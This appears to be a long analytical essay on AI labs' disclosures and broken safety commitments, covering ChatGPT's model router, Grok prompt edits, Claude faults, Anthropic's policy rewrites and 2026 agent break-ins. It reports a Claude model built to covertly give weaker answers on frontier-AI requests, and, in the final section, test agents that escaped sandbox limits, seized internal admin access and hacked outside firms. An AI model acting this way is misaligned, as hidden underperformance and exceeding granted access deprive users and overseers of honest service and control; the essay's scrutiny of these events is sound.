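On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would "soon" start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

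On 27 September, a user on X reported that ChatGPT was already sending some messages to an unlisted model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The evidence was technical data recording which model had produced each answer. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and found that harmless messages could trigger the switch. GPT-5 answered a request to "distil" ChatGPT's last reply, but the safety model answered a nearly identical request that added "That's amazing" and called the chatbot by a pet name.

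Lex is one pseudonymous user with a small sample, but The Decoder reported that others had found similar results. OpenAI also confirmed the router existed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, wrote on 28 September that the company was testing it on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would say which one was active if asked.

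OpenAI had announced its plan for the router 25 days before the discovery, so Lex's description of it as previously undisclosed is overstated. OpenAI also had not said that it would switch models only in cases of acute distress. But few people reading the announcement would have expected a compliment to trigger the switch, and OpenAI had not told users when the system started or shown them a notice when it changed models. It had therefore only partly kept its promise from May.

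Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying customers were furious that they could not turn the router off. Opinion was more divided elsewhere, and many experts and users welcomed the safety features, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. Someone could reasonably support moving a distressed person to a more careful model and still want a visible notice of the switch.

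OpenAI later added a "Used GPT-5" label and a help page explaining it. The label showed users that a switch had happened, but not why. In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), one user rejected the help page's explanation and accused the company of switching models to save resources.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, but did not publish the related safety results until 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

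A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when OpenAI started switching models before it had a notice ready for the second time in five months. It involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Hacker News post *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber who noticed slower and different answers checked the logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 was producing them. OpenAI was diverting requests that looked like possible cyberattacks. According to a statement quoted in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on its developer forum, the company planned to add notifications. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that users could see one by the end of April.

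### Edits to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Two days later, xAI said that someone had violated company policy by making an "unauthorized modification" instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

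xAI had given the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In May the company said that the person responsible had got around its review process, but did not say who it was, as Neowin (2025) pointed out. If both explanations were true, xAI had failed for three months to stop its own staff from rewriting Grok's instructions. Outsiders had no way to rule out a worse possibility, that someone senior had approved the edits.

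xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and it posted them soon afterwards. However, The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same edit caused another incident, in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

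Publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub let outsiders check for changes themselves by comparing versions, which OpenAI's post-mortems did not. But they still had to trust xAI that Grok was using the published text, and an employee who evaded internal review might also leave an edit off GitHub. Changes to the model's weights would not appear there.

### Faults in Claude, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. Some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged two bugs, the first of which had started on 5 August. The company thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped identify the bugs.

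A fuller post-mortem on 17 September described three faults. Anthropic's systems had sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and too often selected lower-quality responses. The first fault affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, according to a summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

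Anthropic said it never reduced quality because of demand, but admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Willison (2025) was "really glad" to see so much detail. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, also appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency".

Anthropic said it was changing its processes to prevent a repeat, but six months later developers were again complaining about Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, audited 6,852 sessions, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that from late February into early March, Claude started reading fewer files before editing code and making more mistakes. She concluded that the tool had become "unusable for complex engineering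 tasks", according to Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026).

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that one change Laurenzo had identified hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning, but said the company had told users through a pop-up.

On 23 April 2026 the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

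| Date | Change | Effect | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Faster but less intelligent answers | 7 April |
| 26 March | Bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour | Claude lost earlier reasoning on every turn and became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | New line in the system prompt limiting the length of messages | Worse coding | 20 April |

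The complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). But the post-mortem did not explain everything in Laurenzo's audit, because the decline she described began in late February, before the first of the three changes.

Anthropic repeated in the post-mortem that it never intentionally degraded its models. Yet its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence, and it chose that setting anyway to make answers faster. The statement is true if "model" means the weights, but a customer who pays for Claude Code and gets worse code is unlikely to care about that distinction.

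The timing also counts against Anthropic. When Axios reported the complaints in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) on 16 April, the company pointed to an early March post about the effort setting, although it had found and fixed the memory bug six days before the article. It may have wanted to finish investigating before saying more, but this left users with an incomplete explanation.

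Anthropic promised to run broader tests on every change to the system prompt and to make the release of changes that might reduce intelligence more gradual. It had also recently set up an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain its product decisions. Less than seven weeks later, it used the account to apologise for a hidden restriction.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a request seemed to involve dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The 319-page system card also described a safeguard that the launch announcement had left out. When someone asked for help developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful. The card said this would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

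Nothing changed after release in this case, and Anthropic had disclosed the policy in writing. But the model could behave differently from one request to the next under the same name, and users could not tell when it did.

Critics responded within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they included AI safety experts who usually agreed with Anthropic as well as its habitual opponents. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that labs used safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, but singled out the hidden filter as the damaging part.

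Safety researchers had a particular reason to object, because they study sandbagging, in which a model secretly performs below its ability, and Anthropic had deliberately built a model to do this. In an online discussion, one safety researcher wrote that colleagues were very reluctant to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but this did little to reassure people whose work closely resembles frontier AI development.

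Anthropic gave in within two days. It apologised, said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (the phrase it had used in April about Claude Code's default effort), and announced that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. In the explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said that an invisible safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

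The researcher in the online discussion had found a weakness in a similar argument. If secrecy makes safeguards harder to defeat, Anthropic should have wanted it even more for biology and cybersecurity, where it had chosen visible notices. Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes. After the reversal, one person checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper saw a notice of the switch to Opus 4.8 and said they would not have known about it otherwise.

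The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new policy, dated 11 June. Among other edits, Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. The company listed these edits, so readers could see that the card had changed and why.

Some people gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the policy, since a lab could probably weaken answers secretly without anyone being able to prove it. Others replied that employees might have leaked the secret, which would have hurt the company far more. Because the backlash began with Anthropic's own document, another lab might conclude that disclosing less is safer. Critics can reduce that incentive by saying that they object to the hidden safeguard and would have been angrier if Anthropic had not mentioned it.

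### How the replies compare

| Change | First public explanation | What outsiders could check | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 5 days after release began | The flattery, but not its cause | OpenAI announced routing in general terms but not its start |
| ChatGPT routing, September 2025 | General notice beforehand; details a day after users found it | Which model answered | Codex rerouting began before on-screen notices |
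| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | 2 days | Published prompts, but not who made the edit | xAI published its prompts as promised |
| Claude server faults, August 2025 | 35 days after the first fault began | The bad answers, but not the faults | Internal tests missed new faults in 2026 |
| Claude Code changes, March–April 2026 | At once for the effort setting; 28 days for the memory bug | Settings and users' own session logs | Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard |
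| Fable 5 safeguard, June 2026 | Same day, in the system card | Nothing at first; on-screen notices after the reversal | Anthropic made the safeguard visible |

Anthropic's 13-day delay in April 2026 is harder to excuse than its 35-day delay in 2025, because in 2026 it had already fixed the memory bug and still waited to disclose it, whereas in 2025 it took longer largely because it did not know what was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much better technical explanations than xAI, but both later surprised their users again. The clearest improvements came when a company gave people something they could see for themselves, such as a label naming the model or a published prompt.

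Most of the recorded anger came from customers, who wanted the product they had paid for. There is little direct evidence that people working on AI safety trusted the labs less after the Claude faults or the Grok edits. The GPT-4o update worried AI experts, but they were concerned mainly about the model's behaviour rather than OpenAI's honesty about it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, examined the update as a case of a chatbot endorsing harmful ideas. Only the Fable 5 dispute produced clear evidence that safety researchers hesitated to rely on a lab's model because of what the lab had hidden.

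## Safety commitments that were rewritten

Anthropic has updated its Responsible Scaling Policy at least eight times since September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known pledge, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. A company can have good reasons for such a change. Anthropic wrote the first version when its models were little more than chatbots, and a rule that looked sensible then may do little for safety now. But people value a promise because it should hold even when the lab would rather break it. If the lab can rewrite the text without anyone noticing, outsiders can learn from it only what the lab intends today.

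A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a lab without any promise would pause over a dangerous model with probability *q*. It then promises to pause, but with probability *r* it will rewrite the promise when the time comes and behave as if it had never made it. If the lab always keeps a promise that it has not rewritten, the promise raises the probability of a pause by:

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*)

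If *q* is 0.1, the promise adds 72 percentage points when *r* is 0.2 but only 9 when *r* is 0.9. Fear of criticism helps keep *r* low, but less so when critics are unlikely to notice a change.

Critics have mostly asked four questions about a revision:

- Did the lab make a promise, or did people only form an impression?
- Did it announce the change?
- Did it give reasons?
- Did it make the change just before the old rule would have forced it to do something costly?

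### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it would not push the frontier of AI capability, meaning it would not release models better than anything its competitors had released. They hoped this would avoid speeding up the race between labs. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, understood this to be the company's policy. The writer Gwern Branwen likewise understood from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research, but release only its second-best models to the public until a competitor caught up.

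Anthropic does not seem to have put in writing a policy of staying behind the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2023 it said only that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Its first two Claude models were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, which fitted the supposed policy, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. When people asked about the earlier understanding, some employees replied that staying behind had been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

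One participant in an online discussion suspected wishful thinking by the safety community, since an "impression" is much weaker evidence than a promise. Wishful thinking could well explain why people who heard about the policy second-hand believed in it. It is a less convincing explanation for Moskovitz and Branwen, who had both spoken to Amodei, though Branwen described his conversation only after Moskovitz's account was public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also believed in the policy, argued that Anthropic should have known people were making major life decisions because of it, and that nobody corrected the record.

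The evidence suggests that Anthropic benefited from a belief that it knew about and did not correct, but it does not establish that the company broke a promise. Another participant in the discussion thought that releasing frontier models had probably been good for the world, but that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

### What the first policy promised

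The Responsible Scaling Policy gave people something firmer to rely on by setting out "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Each set of safeguards corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

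In the 2023 text, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. The original wording also included a weaker version, in which the ASL system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

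Anthropic's employees defended the policy as a real constraint. When a critic complained that it was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

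### Edits in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 in October 2024. In the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company promised a "more flexible and nuanced approach" and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old version. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

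Anthropic was less open about what it had removed. Its first policy had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, compared the versions and found that Anthropic had dropped both promises without announcing it. An outsider pointed out the removal of the ASL-4 promise in a comment on LessWrong. Anthropic acknowledged that removal in the changelog of version 2.1, in March 2025, but Samin says it wrongly presented the removal as a change from version 2.0.

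The company's version log lists redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 2.1. A redline of version 2.0 would have shown readers immediately that the promise about ASL-4 was gone.

The May 2025 change was easier to find but came at a worse time, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards included a security standard meant to prevent theft of model weights. The old policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to stop. An amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government had recruited them. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its log. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has collaborated with the company, thought it might significantly reduce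 the level of security required.

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work mainly on the policy, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff had interpreted the standard differently. Some thought it required protecting the weights even from technical employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered sophisticated insiders, and he believed Anthropic probably met this lower standard.

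If he is right, the edit resolved a real ambiguity by choosing the interpretation that was easier to meet, just before the company had to comply. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly clarified its rule on autonomous models in the system card for a model that critics said had broken that rule. The easier interpretation may have been the right one in both cases, but when a lab clarifies a rule this late, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or lowered a standard it was about to miss.

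### The end of the pause pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table shows how the central commitment changed.

| Version | If safeguards were not ready | If competitors went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment | It might loosen the rules in an emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | It would not train or deploy the model | It "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
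| 3.0 (February 2026) | It makes no general promise to pause | If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe its efforts to get governments to act |

The exception in version 2 allowed Anthropic to follow a reckless competitor across a threshold, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Mowshowitz interpreted version 3.0 as meaning that Anthropic was now willing to cross first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, but Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described a conditional pledge to do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk.

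The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic calls "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than "hard commitments". The goals included starting ambitious research projects on information security and finding better ways to attack its own systems in tests. Anthropic must also publish risk reports. After readers asked for clarification, it added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

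Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning the old approach:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before they finished.
2. Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
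3. A company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept its pledge in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would probably also have found loose definitions much harder to notice than an open change to the pledge.

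Karnofsky, who had argued for the rewrite for about a year, also said the pledge was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

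This is the best argument for the change, because a rule that punishes a lab for reporting danger can make its reports less honest. It is also uncomfortable for Anthropic, because outsiders had relied on those reports while the pressure was building and had only the company's word that it had resisted.

Critics replied that Anthropic had told people something quite different. Habryka said employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Hubinger answered that his old comment had only explained where the limits were, not claimed that they would never move. The policy had always allowed revisions, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and no one could tell that from the text alone if the company could move the limits. Habryka pointed out that the most important condition had been whether Anthropic's leaders would still think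 a pause was a good idea.

Karnofsky was surprised that critics gave so few details of who had promised what, and who had relied on it. Some of the best evidence came from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new policy. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Thomas admitted that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be. Thomas called this "pretty poor judgement" and accepted some of the blame. When asked, Thomas said the pledge had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety, though talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more.

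Anthropic announced the rewrite prominently and explained it at length. It made the change before declaring that any model had crossed the thresholds that worried it most, though its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that one would within two years. Karnofsky did not want to wait until the last moment, because that would teach other labs to drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

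The public still learned of the change late. According to Thomas, staff could read discussions of a policy like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, 13 months before it took effect. Companies rarely publish their drafts, and the board approved this one only shortly before its release. But anyone who took a job at Anthropic in 2025 because of the pause pledge would have wanted to know that people inside the company were already considering replacing it.

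### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI let one of its promises lapse without rewriting it. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its superalignment team over four years. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

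The promise was explicit, but its terms made it hard to check. Because it covered four years, OpenAI could say after ten months that it still had time. It also applied only to the computing power the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the promised 20% would equal 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two. Outsiders could not see how the company divided its chips, so they learned about the shortfall from former employees. Unlike Anthropic's rewrite, the shortfall came with no announcement or stated reasons that outsiders could respond to.

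### Samin's case against Anthropic

In November 2025, three months before the pause pledge disappeared, Samin argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He cited the missing commitments, the supposed policy on the frontier, the secret non-disparagement agreements and the company's lobbying. In July 2023, Amodei had told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits of AI models. A year later, Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state act against unsafe practices before they caused a disaster. It then asked for nine amendments and, by Samin's count, got five in full and three in part, but it never formally supported the bill.

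Samin also criticised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to protect its mission. He doubted that those directors could dismiss the chief executive, but the agreement that might settle this was not public. He concluded that Anthropic was, in practice, an ordinary lab racing its competitors. He asked its employees to demand stronger governance or consider leaving.

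The most substantial reply came from a commenter who disclosed a large holding of OpenAI shares. The commenter agreed that Anthropic had done some shady things and that it was useful to collect them, but objected that Samin mixed facts with guesses. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had warned that New York's RAISE bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Readers could check that this warning was misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. But Samin also said Clark would have known this, which was an inference. The claim that Anthropic cared about commercial success as much as OpenAI did was also hard to test without knowing how each company divided its staff and computing power.

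The same commenter thought Samin had not seriously considered that Anthropic's leaders might have changed their minds, since someone running a lab makes many decisions quickly and can contradict an earlier statement without having lied. They wanted a shorter list of cases in which Anthropic had clearly violated a reasonable standard, because a long list of mixed quality would create general suspicion without showing the company what to fix. Samin replied that a simple conclusion can be accurate even when the evidence is complicated, and asked critics to identify specific errors.

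Another participant argued that it makes little sense to trust or distrust a whole company, because it consists of many people who want different things. That is a good reason not to infer an employee's character from the company's conduct, but someone deciding whether to rely on a published policy still has to judge whether the company as a whole will follow it.

The strongest charge against Anthropic is that commitments are missing, because anyone can check this by comparing the old and new texts, without knowing the company's motives. Anthropic may have removed those promises because it changed its mind, but that would not explain why it failed to mention the removals. The evidence that it deliberately deceived people is much weaker.

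Samin had also asked Anthropic's employees whether their leaders would find a way to justify dropping a promise when they really needed to, and whether they would draw attention to the promises they dropped. Samin expected the leaders to find a justification and keep quiet about the change. In February 2026 Anthropic did justify dropping its central promise, but it drew public attention to the decision.

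### Karnofsky and Soares on trusting a lab

In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky warned that AI labs could do almost unlimited harm and that it was hard to find reliable evidence that a lab's leaders would avoid doing so. He wrote that until AI became truly dangerous, leaders could always argue that they had to move fast now to do good later. Anyone helping a lab stay in the race therefore had to judge its leaders well. He knew of no failsafe way to do this, but thought people could get it roughly right.

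By 2025 he was speaking as an employee of Anthropic and the husband of its president. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that Anthropic was successfully walking a "thin line" between racing to win and putting safety first. His defence of version 3.0 depended less on trusting the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he conceded that nothing in the text forces Anthropic to produce good risk reports or roadmaps, but argued that outsiders could compare them with other companies' and press for improvements. He also wrote that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

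One commenter on LessWrong wanted more than a single sentence on this last point. Anthropic had dropped its pledge partly because governments lacked the will to slow AI down. Another commenter replied that the company's leaders had helped cause that lack of will by publicly dismissing the idea of a pause. If incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon something good for human survival, this commenter wrote, the company should be "screaming from the rooftops".

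Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), published on 19 November. Leaders of AI companies admit that their work might destroy humanity, but say that they can't stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether that could justify building the technology, but he was confident that people who take on this responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly leave them no choice.

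Soares cited an interview that September as evidence that Anthropic was failing to do this. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject to a recent resignation and said the concerns of the person who had resigned were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim that person disavowed almost immediately. Soares's standard is harder to apply than a written policy, because nobody can list everything in a company's power. But it does test whether the company acts as if it believes its own reasons for changing, which an honest changelog can't do.

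In October, Amodei had answered a related list of charges from Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode. Calvin criticized version 3.0 and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility and admitted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, including its support for California's SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

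Such sacrifices are better evidence of good intentions than statements, just as opening records is better evidence than an apology. But most of them are decisions that Anthropic made at the time, and critics of version 3.0 doubted whether it would keep a promise about the future. Mowshowitz had drawn this distinction in April, when he had more hope that a lab would take a particular stand now than that it would take one later because it had said it would.

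### Whether openness cost less trust

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, according to outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI, but readers can check their finding against the companies' published policies.

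The spread of these changes supports Anthropic's claim that a single company could not sustain the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. The spread also supports critics who had said all along that voluntary commitments would fail once they became a burden.

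It is harder to judge whether a lab loses less trust by revising its commitments openly than by revising them quietly, because Anthropic's open change was also by far its largest. In the short run, the open change seems to have damaged trust more. Newspapers reported that Anthropic had abandoned its main safety promise, and one reader of Mowshowitz's blog stopped taking the company's statements at face value altogether. By contrast, the removals in October 2024 had drawn very little attention at the time.

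People who followed both kinds of change closely still judged the open one less harshly. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing it and wrote, "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." Habryka thought the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but wanted people to hold it accountable for the broken promise. Both were angry mainly about what employees had said in 2023 and 2024. Samin cited the quiet removals when arguing that Anthropic's leaders could not be relied on at all. This fits the trust game described earlier, in which lies did more lasting damage than losses alone.

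Anthropic's openness meant that critics could still believe its descriptions of its current policy after February 2026, but many no longer believed its promises. When Thomas wrote that the company was "committed" to disclosing more about its internal models, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz suggested "intending" instead.

A lab that cares only about its reputation may still prefer to make changes quietly. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of noticing an edit, announcing it is better for the lab's reputation only if discovery would do more than ten times as much damage as the announcement. Redlines make concealment less attractive by making edits easy to find, and critics can do the same by treating a concealed revision as worse than an announced one. The reader who had lost faith in Anthropic worried that the safety community was doing the reverse, punishing Anthropic for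 breaking its promises more than it punished OpenAI for caring less about safety in the first place.

Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that significantly hurts the company.

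## How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the 2026 agent break-ins

When a model misbehaves during a lab's own tests, the lab usually holds the records, whereas critics of Anthropic's policy changes could compare the old and new texts. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Anthropic then searched its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Both companies published what they knew within a week of finding out, and both later revised their accounts in ways that made the companies look worse.

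### OpenAI's notice and what it added later

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents misbehaving inside the company's network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

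OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", said it had run the test without some of its usual safeguards, and described its findings as preliminary. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't say when. It later became clear that the company had been unaware of the break-in for about a week.

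Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI's notice had quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. On 25 July he urged the company to adopt "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked it to release the details of the hack for others to study, and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence.

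OpenAI added dated updates to its notice on 28 and 29 July. It explained that the "pre-release model" it had mentioned was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Its staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference in early August that the events leading to the attack had begun in May.

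The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. In it, OpenAI described several warnings that had not led it to stop the tests for good:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
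- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI said that the leaders handling the 5 July alert had not known about the message board or understood why it mattered. The company conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It admitted fault more plainly in a blog post published the same day, writing that these signals "should have" done so.

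The attack was also much larger than the July notice had suggested. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, according to Forlini, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

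On 28 July, OpenAI said it knew of no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. A month later, it disclosed that agents had also gained administrator access to part of its own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The July statement may have referred only to other companies' systems, but OpenAI did not say so.

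Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents, and that Hugging Face had published a more technical account, with lines of code, four weeks earlier. The report also left out the agent messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat, though the company quoted several messages in the blog post.

### Anthropic's three incidents, then four

Anthropic started searching its test runs for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's notice, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. On 27 July it notified the victims it could reach and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*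 noted that one victim had still not heard from Anthropic by then.

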